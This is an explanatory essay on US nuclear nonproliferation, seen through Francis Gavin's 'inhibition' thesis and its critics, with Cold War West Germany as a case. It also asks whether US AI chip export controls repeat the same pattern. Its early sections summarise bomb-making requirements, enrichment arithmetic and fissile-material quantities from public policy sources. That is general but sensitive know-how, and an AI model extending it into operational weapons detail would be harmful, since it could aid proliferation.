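# Nuclear Nonproliferation as a Strategy of Dominance, and Whether AI Restrictions Repeat It

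## What do nonproliferation, primacy and AI export controls mean?

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to states that do not have them. The United States built the first such weapons in 1945 and has led that effort for most of the time since then, using treaties, alliances, sanctions and occasionally threats of force. Since 2022 it has also restricted foreign access to the most advanced computer chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and in June 2026 it barred foreigners from two AI models. Both policies raise the question of whether a dominant state that limits who may have a powerful technology is protecting the world, its own position, or both.

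There are good grounds for thinking that the strongest state pursues nuclear nonproliferation both for the common good and to preserve its dominance, and *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) sets them out briefly. Nonproliferation is a global public good because other states benefit from it whether or not they help provide it. The strongest state has the most reason to provide it, because its interests lie closest to those of the international system as a whole. But it can also send its forces almost anywhere, so it loses the most freedom of action when other states acquire a weapon that could stop it. Since both motives lead to much the same policy, it is hard to tell them apart from the state's actions. Evidence has to come from what officials told one another, or from cases where the motives would lead to different policies.

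The historian Francis Gavin has done more than anyone to press the self-interested reading. His article *Strategies of Inhibition* (*International Security*, 2015), published while he held a chair in nuclear security policy at MIT, covers seven decades of American policy. "Inhibition" is his word for US efforts to slow, halt or reverse the spread of nuclear weapons, and to limit the consequences where that fails. A review of his later essays, Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk*, grants that the reading has some validity but argues that the norm against the spread of the bomb matters more than the motives behind that norm. The reviewer, who spent part of the 1990s urging restraint on India and Pakistan, also recalls that such visitors were called "nonproliferation ayatollahs" there, which suggests that motives may matter more to the states that have to live under the norm.

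### What a state needs to build a bomb

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron splits a nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Only a few materials, called fissile materials, can sustain this reaction, and the two that matter for weapons are uranium-235 and plutonium-239.

According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Going Nuclear* (2001), a state building a nuclear weapon needs a design, a set of non-nuclear parts, some assurance that everything works together, and a means of delivery, in addition to fissile material. The design is the easy part. American college students have produced plausible ones from unclassified information, though a weapon that an army could rely on takes a technical team with money and special facilities. The non-nuclear parts include explosives that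 squeeze the core and electronics that set them off at the right instant. Iraq worked on these for several years before the 1991 Gulf War without succeeding. An aircraft, ship or truck can carry a crude bomb, but a missile warhead must be small enough to fit the nose cone and tough enough to survive launch and re-entry.

Obtaining the material is the hard step. About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, whose atoms have three more neutrons but behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate the two. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?* explains that enrichment plants instead turn the uranium into a gas and spin it at high speed in centrifuges, which use the tiny difference in weight to raise the share of uranium-235 a little with each pass. Power reactors generally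 run on uranium enriched to 3.5 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to 90 percent or more.

Enriching uranium to the 5 percent used in power stations takes most of the work needed to reach the 90 percent used in weapons. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. To reach 5 percent, a plant must remove 860 atoms of uranium-238, leaving 7 atoms of uranium-235 in a total of 140. To reach 90 percent, it has to remove only about 132 more. (Real plants also lose some uranium-235 in the waste, but the proportions hold roughly.) The same centrifuges serve both purposes. Governments therefore watch "breakout time", the time a country with an enrichment plant would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Council on Foreign Relations says this is often just months.

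A nuclear bomb needs only a small amount of fissile material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assumes in its rules that a first bomb takes 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. The Carnegie Endowment cites lower estimates of 16 kilograms of uranium or 6 of plutonium for a state with little technical skill, and as little as 5 or 3 for an advanced one. But a plant would have to process at least 3.2 tonnes of natural uranium to collect the 22.5 kilograms of uranium-235 in 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent.

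Plutonium offers a second route to a bomb. It hardly exists in nature, so a state makes it by exposing uranium to neutrons in a reactor and then extracting it from the spent fuel. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) rates this extraction as easier than enrichment, because plutonium and uranium are different elements and can be separated by established chemical methods. Spent fuel is intensely radioactive, however, so the work requires heavy shielding and remote handling. The United States took both routes during the Second World War, dropping a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. In his announcement of the Hiroshima bombing, quoted by Feiveson, Glaser and colleagues, President Harry Truman said the effort had required "two great plants and many lesser works."

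Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can therefore focus on a few kinds of facility and the equipment and material that go into them. But the barrier is not permanent. Enrichment technology has spread through illicit transfers, most notoriously from Pakistan to North Korea and Iran, and the Union of Concerned Scientists warns that as this continues, more groups can overcome the technical obstacles.

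### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the nuclear-armed states

The main legal instrument against that spread is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Article IX of the text published by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. States that first tested a device after that date cannot qualify. Five states meet the definition: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China.

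The five promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help any other state acquire them (Article I). The remaining members promise not to receive, make or seek help in making them (Article II), and they accept IAEA inspections, which the treaty calls safeguards, on all their peaceful nuclear work (Article III). In exchange, as many members understand it, all parties keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy (Article IV), and every party promises to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, though with no deadline (Article VI). A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

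Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the five that the treaty recognizes, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003. Israel does not publicly acknowledge having the bomb. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) assigns almost 86 percent of them to the United States and Russia. China has around 620 and is adding to its arsenal faster than any other country. North Korea has perhaps 60.

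Historians and political scientists used to sort states into nuclear and non-nuclear, as a count of nine does. Gavin's *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age* describes how newer scholarship has replaced this with something closer to a spectrum, on which some states keep the means to build a bomb without building one, and others own bombs without admitting it. A policy of nonproliferation can therefore succeed or fail by degrees.

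### Grand strategy, primacy and security guarantees

Whether such a policy serves the world or its sponsor is partly a question about grand strategy. Scholars use this term loosely, but Silove (2017), in *Beyond the Buzzword*, finds broad agreement that a grand strategy is long-term, concerns the state's highest priorities, and combines military, diplomatic and economic means. Silove distinguishes three meanings of the term: a deliberate plan, a set of guiding principles, or a pattern in how the state behaves. This distinction helps in judging any claim that the United States has followed one nuclear strategy since 1945, because presidents with quite different plans could still have produced a consistent pattern, and showing the pattern would not prove that anyone planned it.

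Primacy is the position of a state much more powerful than any other, and also the policy of keeping that position. Some writers use the word more narrowly. In *America Revived*, a Council on Foreign Relations report on the grand strategies open to the United States, Blackwill defines it as remaining the unrivalled superpower in every region and preventing any equal from emerging. Its pillars include preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and winning the high-technology race with China, so the doctrine already includes both halves of the question. On this definition, though, primacy became possible only when the Soviet Union collapsed, and no president then adopted it as a strategy. Gavin's history starts in 1945, so only the broader sense fits it.

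How much primacy the United States still has depends on how it is measured. Anderson and colleagues cite an index of the resources a state needs to fight and win a conventional war. The American share of the world total on this index was above 20 percent throughout the 1960s but had fallen to 13 percent by 2016, when China's share was 23 percent. The index probably overstates China's power, since it counts resources such as population and steel output, on which a large poor country scores well. Still, the other measures that Anderson and colleagues examine also show the United States losing ground to China.

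A security guarantee is a promise by a strong state to defend a weaker one. Guarantees support nonproliferation because a state that trusts a powerful protector has less need of its own bomb. The United States avoided peacetime alliances for roughly its first century and a half. *To Stem the Tide* (Gavin 2015) describes how, after 1945, it offered guarantees around the world to states that stayed non-nuclear. It also stationed forces abroad to make the promises believable. Containing the Soviet Union was also an obvious motive, and how much each motive mattered is disputed.

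### Frontier models and the chips behind them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text, computer code and images, and can then answer questions, write software or carry out long tasks on a computer. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the leading ones. Their closest foreign competitors are Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba.

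A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Each weight sets how strongly one part of the model's calculation affects another. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without its maker's permission. Several Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download. The leading American firms keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet, so they can see who is using a model and cut a customer off.

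Training sets the weights. The computer takes a passage of text, predicts the next word, measures how wrong the prediction was, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Almost all of the work is multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. An AI chip is a processor that does thousands of these calculations at once, with very fast memory beside it and fast links to other chips.

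Training Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights released in 2024, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the time, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a single chip would have needed nearly 1,300 years. Meta used about 16,000 H100s, which could do the work in about a month at full speed. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. Developers have since built clusters of more than a hundred thousand chips.

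Running a finished model takes far less computing than training it, but a large model still needs more than one chip. At two bytes for each weight, the Llama model takes up 810 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy needs at least eleven chips. A company with hundreds of millions of users has to run many copies, and models that work for hours on one task use even more computing. The supply of chips therefore limits how widely a country can use AI as well as what it can build.

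Few firms can make these chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and AMD and Google design others. None of the three manufactures its own chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, largely in Taiwan. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. The fast memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. China has its own chip designers, most prominently Huawei, and its own manufacturer, SMIC. But SMIC has had to work without extreme ultraviolet machines because the Dutch government has not let ASML ship them to China.

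### How an export licence works

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to transfer goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. Governments have long applied such rules to nuclear equipment, and Gavin counts them among the tools of inhibition. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on products with both civilian and military uses, including AI chips.

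The bureau publishes a list of controlled items with technical thresholds, so a chip may be covered only if its performance exceeds a certain level. A company that wants to sell abroad checks its product against the list, then considers the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Most American exports need no licence. When one is required, the company applies to Commerce, where officials review the case with colleagues from the State, Defense and Energy departments. They can approve the sale, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as a ban on resale. The regulations often set out in advance how officials are likely to decide. Under a "presumption of denial", for example, the applicant can expect a refusal. Some sales that would otherwise need a licence can go ahead without an application under a "licence exception" if they meet set terms.

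Washington also claims authority over some goods that foreigners make abroad with American software or equipment, which allows it to regulate a chip that TSMC manufactures in Taiwan and ships directly to a third country. It treats the release of controlled technical knowledge to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so an engineer in California may need a licence to show a file to a foreign colleague.

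## Why would a dominant state deny the bomb even to its friends?

Many of the governments that considered building nuclear weapons between the 1950s and the 1970s were friends of the United States. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) lists West Germany, Italy, Norway, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan among them. Their bombs would have strengthened the forces facing the Soviet Union at little cost to the American taxpayer, yet Washington worked to keep the bomb from friends as well as enemies. The most influential academic theory of nuclear weapons gives no good reason for this policy. Gavin built his account of inhibition on this gap between the theory and what American leaders did.

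### What the theory of the nuclear revolution predicts

The political scientists Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz are the leading figures in the nuclear revolution school. One of its founders, Bernard Brodie, wrote in 1946 that the main purpose of armed forces would change from winning wars to preventing them. Before nuclear weapons, a state kept itself safe by being able to beat an invader, so its safety depended on how strong its neighbours were, and whatever it did to feel safer made them feel less safe. Nuclear weapons break that connection because a state needs only enough of them to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy several of the attacker's cities, which strategists call a second-strike capability.

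A few nuclear weapons might be enough to deter an attacker. As a rough illustration, suppose a government would accept 10,000 deaths to conquer a neighbour, and the neighbour's surviving warheads could kill two million people. If only deaths counted, the war would not be worth fighting once the chance of retaliation rose above 0.5 percent, because the expected deaths would then exceed 10,000. The size of the attacker's army hardly matters, and neither does the size of its nuclear arsenal, unless it has enough accurate weapons to destroy the neighbour's before the neighbour can launch them.

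According to *Rethinking the Bomb* (Gavin, 2019), members of the school conclude from this that having more weapons than a rival brings no real advantage because, in Waltz's words, "not much is required to deter." They also think that states become more careful when they acquire the bomb, so its spread may even make the world calmer. Waltz thought American opposition would not stop a government that felt insecure and believed the bomb would help. He also thought nuclear weapons "make alliances obsolete", since a state that can protect itself does not need a protector. The political scientist Joshua Rovner has argued that if American leaders had believed all this, they would have kept a small arsenal, given up on missile defence and helped new nuclear states build secure forces, but they did none of these things.

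The theory does well on its most important prediction. There has been no third world war, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Gavin thinks deterrence must have played a large part in this, though he stresses how hard it is to establish why something did not happen. He disputes the theory's other predictions, especially those about the United States.

### What the United States did instead

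Few countries have been safer from invasion than the United States, which has oceans on two sides and has faced almost no threat of conquest since its Civil War ended in 1865. In *Beyond Deterrence*, Gavin doubts that scrapping all its long-range nuclear weapons overnight would make an invasion more likely today, or would have done so fifty years ago. Yet the United States has spent more on nuclear weapons than any other state, and its war plans called for using them early, even first. In the Berlin crisis that began in 1958, American leaders risked nuclear war over West Berlin, which was a hundred miles inside enemy territory and, in Gavin's judgement, had no strategic value.

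American leaders also refused to accept that the bomb would spread. President Dwight Eisenhower compared nonproliferation to "sitting on the beach and waiting for the rising tide to stop," and precedent supported him. Gavin points out that gunpowder, the Gatling gun and the battleship all spread despite efforts to stop them, and that arms treaties before 1945 rarely worked for long. The United States was an unlikely country to try to do better, given its traditional dislike of peacetime alliances and large standing armies. But by Gavin's account, every president from Harry Truman onwards kept trying.

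### Nuclear weapons as equalizers

Gavin's explanation is that the bomb equalizes power by letting a weak state deter or harm a strong one. In a passage that Arms Control Wonk quotes, he says Washington wanted to stem this effect out of a "self-interested desire" to protect American security and dominance. As the arithmetic above shows, a poor country with a handful of warheads that can survive an attack can threaten about as much loss as a rich one can.

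A medium-sized state that wants only to avoid invasion gains a great deal from nuclear deterrence. The strongest state in the world gains little, because nobody was going to invade it anyway, and it loses the use of its superior army, economy and influence, which would let it do much as it liked in a world without the bomb. Jervis observed that nuclear weapons are arguably all that prevents the United States from dominating the world by force. Gavin gives the example of North Korea, a "sixth-rate state" that can nonetheless affect American policy. He also quotes a senior official of the George W. Bush administration as saying, "My ideal number of nuclear-weapons states is one."

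This gives the United States two reasons to oppose the spread of the bomb: to avoid being attacked and to keep its freedom of action. The abstract of Gavin's 2015 article mentions both. In an essay published that August, he ranked freedom of action first, arguing that any state or terrorist group that attacked the United States with a nuclear weapon would be committing suicide. The ranking matters because every country wants to avoid nuclear attack, but not every country wants an unhindered American military, and many would prefer a more constrained one. But deterrence does not prevent accidents, and each new nuclear state adds to the places where one could happen. An official could therefore believe firmly in deterrence and still oppose proliferation mainly for safety.

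### How a nuclear-armed ally causes trouble

The freedom-of-action argument is easy to follow when applied to enemies. It needs another step for friends, since the United States had no plans to invade West Germany or Japan. An ally limits its protector in ways other than deterring an invasion.

An ally with its own deterrent needs its protector less and can ignore its wishes more easily. The political scientist Mark Bell studied whether this happened to Britain, in one of four articles reviewed in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). He found that Britain's behaviour changed around 1955, when it acquired the means to deliver its bombs, and not in 1952, when it first tested one. After 1955 London gave firmer support to its junior allies and acted more independently of Washington in the Middle East. One reviewer, Hal Brands, noted that Bell has no evidence that the bomb played a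 part in the particular decisions he describes. Another, Leopoldo Nuti, questioned whether conduct in one region says much about British policy in Europe. The case is suggestive at best, but Britain was also America's closest ally, so one would expect the effect to be mildest there. France, which tested a bomb in 1960, was a far more difficult ally, and China became a difficult one for Moscow. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in another of the four articles, argue that "newly obstreperous" nuclear allies made both superpowers keener to enforce limits.

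A nuclear-armed ally could also draw its protector into a war. If an American ally with a few warheads came under conventional attack from the Soviet Union and threatened to fire them, Moscow might strike first to remove the threat, or Washington might have to intervene before either side fired. In both cases, a foreign government would have made the decision that mattered most to American survival. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, calls this being pulled "catalytically" into conflict and credits the idea to the political scientist Vipin Narang. A guarantee to a non-nuclear ally carries a similar danger, but the American president keeps control of the nuclear weapons.

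Finally, one country's bomb alarms its neighbours and may lead them to build their own. West Germany was the most dangerous case. The Western allies needed its industry and soldiers to hold back the larger armies of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. But in Gavin's view, a West German bomb would have caused the gravest kind of crisis and perhaps a war, and he suggests that Bonn's interest in one arguably led Moscow to start the Berlin crisis. Nuti cites a document, found by the historian Balazs Szalontai, in which a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, while a West German one would "evoke the danger of World War III." By that measure, a democratic ally's bomb was more dangerous than a neutral country's or even some rivals'.

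The French general Pierre Gallois thought the United States should do the opposite and encourage its European allies to get the bomb once Soviet missiles could reach American cities. An ally defending its own soil can make a more believable threat than a protector across an ocean that would risk losing New York to defend Hamburg. *Rethinking the Bomb* lists this among the plausible policies that American presidents rejected, and notes that it would have secured the allies without an expensive commitment that exposed the United States to attack.

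Gavin argues that the United States wanted to escape vulnerability, yet it chose a policy that put its own cities at risk to defend other countries' territory. His argument works only if American leaders thought that control over their allies was worth that risk, or that a world with fifteen or twenty nuclear states would be even more dangerous. In the second case the motive was hardly selfish, because the allies would have lived in that world too.

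### A third mission beside containment and openness

Historians usually explain American foreign policy after 1945 by two aims. Containment was the effort to limit Soviet power, and openness was the spread of trade, investment and liberal capitalism under American leadership. Gavin proposes a third aim, inhibition, which his article's abstract calls "an independent and driving feature" of national security policy. Testing this claim means looking for policies that containment and openness would not produce.

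The United States worked with the Soviet Union to keep the bomb from third countries, including America's own allies, and this is the clearest sign that its policy had aims beyond containing the Soviet Union. Gavin's explanation is that the policy, which he calls inhibition, targets a technology rather than a territory, a market or a type of government. He saw the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme in the same way. Critics complained that it did nothing about Iran's support for terrorism, but the Obama administration had set that issue aside to restrict the technology, much as earlier presidents had set aside their opposition to communism.

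According to *Rethinking the Bomb*, the United States sought nuclear superiority even after losing its monopoly in 1949. For about fifteen years it tried to keep far more deliverable weapons than anyone else. By the 1970s it had reluctantly accepted rough equality in numbers with the Soviet Union and signed treaties to that effect. It then spent heavily on quality, building more accurate missiles and better means of finding Soviet submarines and mobile launchers. Such forces are suited to counterforce, which means attacking the enemy's nuclear forces, and are most useful to the side that fires first, because a late strike hits silos that are already empty. A 2003 study from RAND, a research institute with close ties to the American military, found the planned American force larger than deterrence required and best suited to a pre-emptive strike on Russia's and China's arsenals.

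Gavin connects this spending to the promises made to allies. The United States had promised to use nuclear weapons if the Warsaw Pact overran West Germany. Once Moscow could answer by destroying American cities, a West German chancellor had good reason to wonder whether any president would keep that promise. An American force able to destroy much of the Soviet arsenal first would make the promise less dangerous to keep. The West Germans also wanted the weapons to land on Warsaw Pact territory and not on their own, which again favoured an early strike. Trust in the American promise weakened the case for a German bomb. Arms Control Wonk quotes Gavin's argument that, had Washington accepted parity, few of the states under its protection "would have believed its promise to defend them."

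Some scholars instead explain the arsenal by rivalry between the armed services and the interests of the weapons bureaucracy. *Rethinking the Bomb* grants that these played a part, but argues that the search for an advantage lasted through many administrations and continued after the Cold War, when budgets and threats had changed completely. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that superiority isn't worth having because nuclear crises are too personal and uncertain for it to decide them. That is a criticism of the policy and doesn't explain why Washington pursued it.

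A more serious objection is that superiority also served containment, since the missiles that reassured Bonn were supposed to deter Moscow. Containment can therefore explain the decision to defend West Germany and much of the accompanying arsenal, but not why Washington refused to let West Germany have its own nuclear weapons. Inhibition is needed to explain that refusal, so it explains superiority only indirectly, through a security guarantee that had other purposes too.

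The United States kept its alliances after the Cold War and expanded some of them, even though there was no longer a Soviet Union to contain. Gavin infers that nuclear considerations had always been one reason for the alliances, because Germany, Japan and others would still have wanted bombs if the guarantees had lapsed. Openness predicts much the same thing, since NATO's new members were also new markets and new democracies. Recent events support part of Gavin's case. Dalton (2026) observes that many of the states most likely to seek nuclear weapons now live under American protection, among them Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, and attributes this to anxiety in allied capitals. Guarantees do seem to reduce the demand for bombs, but this doesn't show that Washington kept the alliances for that reason.

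### Did Soviet strength change American policy?

Brands, a historian of American strategy, was mostly persuaded, writing in the H-Diplo/ISSF forum that Gavin makes "a plausible case" for inhibition as a third grand strategy, or perhaps a third pillar of a single one. His main reservation was about how the guarantees worked. He wondered whether the promise to defend front-line states such as West Germany and South Korea mattered as much as the American troops stationed there to back it up.

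Nuti, who has written a history of Italy's nuclear ambitions, was harder to convince, and his main objection concerns the 1960s. During the 1950s the United States wanted both to strengthen NATO and to keep the bomb from spreading within it. It tried, for example, to stop Euratom, the European atomic energy community, from developing its own separation plant. But after the crises that shook the alliance in 1956 and 1957, the Eisenhower administration began to share some of its nuclear weapons with the allies. When a congressional committee inspected the American bases in Europe in 1960, it found that control over some of the weapons had become dangerously weak. A few years later the United States dropped nuclear sharing and negotiated a nonproliferation treaty with Moscow instead.

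Gavin attributes this turn to China's progress towards a bomb and West Germany's interest in one, which "elevated the importance of inhibition." Nuti thinks the growth of Soviet power was responsible. As long as the United States was practically invulnerable, it could put missiles in Europe and give its allies some say over them at little risk to itself. Once the Soviet Union could strike back at American cities, a mistake at a base in Italy or Turkey might lead to the destruction of Washington. Avoiding war then became more important than pleasing the allies, and the crises over Berlin and Cuba reinforced this priority. Nuti sees nonproliferation as partly an "off-spring" of this change, not its cause.

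Gavin's 2026 essay contains something of a reply to Nuti, although Gavin does not present it as one. He dates the decisive bargain in Europe to 1963, when the United States committed itself to keeping West Germany non-nuclear and the Soviet Union stopped pressing its demands on West Berlin. He says the United States still had overwhelming nuclear superiority then. If so, parity came too late to explain the bargain. But Nuti's argument requires only enough Soviet weapons to make Americans afraid, not full parity, and Gavin himself describes West Germans worrying at the time that the United States would not expose its cities to save them.

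The two accounts are more compatible than either suggests. Soviet missiles made American promises to defend allies less believable. This gave the allies more reason to want their own bombs, which in turn gave Washington more reason to stop them. Nonproliferation was an American goal before and after the shift, but Nuti is probably right that it did not cause the shift by itself.

Nuti also says that Gavin puts "slightly too much emphasis on continuity" and too little on the exceptions. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Washington needed Pakistan's help and eased its opposition to the Pakistani bomb. Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, said of that opposition that "we will now set that aside for the time being." After the September 2001 attacks, the Bush administration made a deal with India, even though India was outside the NPT. Gavin does allow for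 such cases in his 2015 article. He writes that inhibition has to be judged by its trade-offs with containment and openness, and by the preferences of each new president. He claims only that inhibition was "often" independent of the other two, and Nuti would like to know how often.

These exceptions show that inhibition usually gave way when it conflicted with an urgent need to oppose Moscow. It may still have been a goal in its own right, because governments set aside many goals in an emergency. But the exceptions are evidence against a single plan carried out since 1945. Gavin has found something closer to what Silove calls a pattern, as distinct from a plan.

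Elisabeth Roehrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency and another of the reviewers, suspects that officials helped to make the pattern look neater than it was. While seeking the NPT, Lyndon Johnson's administration claimed in background papers that every administration since the Second World War had worked to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The papers left out Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, which many scholars think helped the bomb to spread. Yet Roehrlich has also found one of the best pieces of evidence for Gavin's argument. In February 1956, as officials prepared to negotiate the agency's founding statute, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser Harold Stassen told them that the priority was to "prevent, retard, or minimize" nuclear weapons programmes in other countries. Those three verbs, underlined in the record of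 the meeting, closely match the definition of inhibition that Gavin gave almost sixty years later.

### What would not count as inhibition?

Julia Macdonald, a political scientist, thought Gavin's case compelling but saw a problem in its breadth. The policies that he and others describe as nonproliferation include civilian nuclear cooperation, the placing of American nuclear weapons on allied soil, and even the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several countries. In the H-Diplo/ISSF forum, Macdonald asks what would not count as inhibition if Washington was practising it both when it withheld nuclear technology and when it shared it. She accepts that the articles under review use documents to show what officials were trying to achieve. But that becomes harder as the list of policies grows, and Gavin concedes that scholars will have to dig deeper to make some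 of the connections.

Some policies would be evidence against his general claim. *Rethinking the Bomb* names several choices that American presidents could have made, including helping allies in Europe and Asia get their own nuclear weapons. A president who did that and welcomed the result would have abandoned inhibition. Some people still support "friendly proliferation", meaning that Washington would permit or help certain allies to acquire the bomb. Chevreuil (2026) traces the present debate to Donald Trump's first administration. As a candidate in 2016, Trump had described Japanese and South Korean bombs as inevitable and potentially good for the United States. Dalton argues that the inevitability is an illusion and that Washington should say clearly where it stands.

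Macdonald's objection is stronger against claims about particular policies. American warheads in West Germany might have been there to stop the Red Army, to prevent a German bomb, or to satisfy generals who wanted them. Probably each reason motivated some of the people involved. The essay admits that guesses about how nuclear weapons shaped events are almost impossible to verify, because nobody can observe the wars and weapons programmes that did not happen. Documents such as the Stassen memorandum are therefore better evidence for Gavin's case than policies that are merely consistent with it, however many there are.

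### Does the motive matter if the norm holds?

Michael Krepon, who wrote the Arms Control Wonk review, thought that the norm mattered more than the motive behind it. His best evidence that such norms work comes from chemical weapons. Armies used them widely in the First World War. After the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use, armies in Europe largely kept them off the battlefield in the Second, although Japan used them in China. Later cases, such as Iraq's gas attacks on Iran in the 1980s, were few. Governments signed the protocol for many reasons, and the purity of those reasons probably made no difference to soldiers in France in 1944.

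Krepon's argument is strongest for rules that bind every state equally, as the ban on using gas did, but the NPT recognizes five nuclear-weapon states and holds the rest to a different rule. Gavin remarks on the "obvious hypocrisy" of promoting such treaties while planning to spend a fortune on better weapons, and by 2019 the United States planned to spend an extra $1.3 trillion over a few decades. He also suspects that most presidents would have preferred a world without nuclear weapons, because American conventional forces would then have had no equal. So even a sincere American commitment to disarmament would fit a self-interested reading of American policy. If that reading is right, Washington will support the norm only while it serves American power, and a government deciding whether to rely on the norm has reason to ask how long that support will last.

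## How did the United States hold back the bomb, and how well did it work?

A government considering a nuclear weapon weighs the security and standing it would gain against the expense and trouble. The United States has tried to influence both sides of that decision. Treaties and export rules make a weapons programme slower and harder to hide, threats make it riskier, and promises of protection reduce the need for it. Washington usually combined these measures, so it is hard to say which of them worked in a given case.

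### Law, threats and promises

The oldest legal tool was a 1946 American law that closed off nuclear information to foreigners, including the British, who had worked on the wartime bomb. Such secrecy delays a programme but gives a government no reason to stop wanting one. The NPT does more, because a member that wants a bomb must cheat under inspection or announce that it is leaving, so other governments may learn of its plans while the weapon is still months or years off. The treaty also affects what a government expects of its neighbours. Coe and Vaynman argue that most states comply willingly if they trust the great powers to stop the rest, since giving up the bomb then doesn't put them at a disadvantage to their rivals.

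The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* identifies the treaty's lack of enforcement provisions as a weakness. That left punishment to individual states, above all the United States. In 1976 and 1977 Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries importing certain equipment for enrichment or for reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from spent fuel.

*Stopping the Bomb*, a book by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, argues that threats of this kind work only if the target believes them and depends on the United States for trade, aid or troops (reviewed in Saunders, Coe and colleagues 2019). An ally knows that a president who values it will be tempted to forgive it. A law that limits the president's discretion makes punishment more likely, and so makes the threat more believable.

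Assurance, through security guarantees, troops and consultation over nuclear plans, gives an ally less reason to want a bomb instead of making one harder or riskier to get. But no president can bind a successor. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that an ally in a dangerous place will therefore want a bomb as a hedge, however firm the promise looks today. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, cites Gerzhoy's figure that 12 of the 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Several of them, including South Korea, Taiwan and West Germany, hosted American troops and nuclear weapons at the time.

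Gerzhoy's remedy is to combine the promise of protection with a threat to withdraw it. An exposed ally would most like both American protection and its own bomb, and reassurance alone leaves it free to seek both. If Washington makes clear that getting a bomb will end the protection, the ally has to choose, and one that cannot defend itself will choose protection. But it must also believe that the protection will continue if it complies, because otherwise giving up the bomb could leave it with neither.

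### West Germany, 1954 to 1969

In 1954 the Western allies made West German rearmament and NATO membership conditional on a nuclear renunciation. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer gave a legal promise not to produce nuclear weapons on West German soil, but it did not forbid making them elsewhere or getting them from someone else.

Two years later Adenauer had reason to want those options. In July 1956 the *New York Times* reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to cut the US Army by a third. Adenauer protested to Washington and wrote privately that autumn that American troops would leave Germany within four years at most. He made Franz Josef Strauss, his minister for atomic affairs, defence minister. By the end of 1957 West Germany had secretly joined France and Italy in a project to develop nuclear weapons. Charles de Gaulle cancelled the project soon after he returned to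 power in France in 1958.

Besides worrying about troop cuts, Adenauer was troubled that one man in Washington would decide whether to use the nuclear weapons that protected West Germany, and he feared that his country would become a "discriminated third-rate power" without its own, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Germany's new old nuclear dilemma*.

American pressure on West Germany came late. President Eisenhower did not object to a West German bomb, on the principle of "one main enemy at a time", according to the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*. Most of his officials disagreed with him, as did his successor, John F. Kennedy. Eisenhower's position is a serious exception, in the most dangerous case, to Gavin's claim that every president since Truman tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

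When Kennedy asked Adenauer whether the 1954 promise still held, the chancellor answered that it did as long as circumstances stayed the same. In September 1962 Kennedy told the British defence minister that if the Germans began a weapons programme, the United States would have to reconsider keeping forces in Europe and "might even have to 'haul out.'" After Adenauer signed a friendship treaty with de Gaulle in January 1963, Kennedy threatened to withdraw the troops unless Bonn drew back from military cooperation with France. His intelligence agencies, however, could find no weapons programme. The American embassy had reported in 1962 that there was no deliberate intention to start one, though some leaders kept the possibility "at back of their minds", and a national estimate of June 1963 also reported no sign of such plans.

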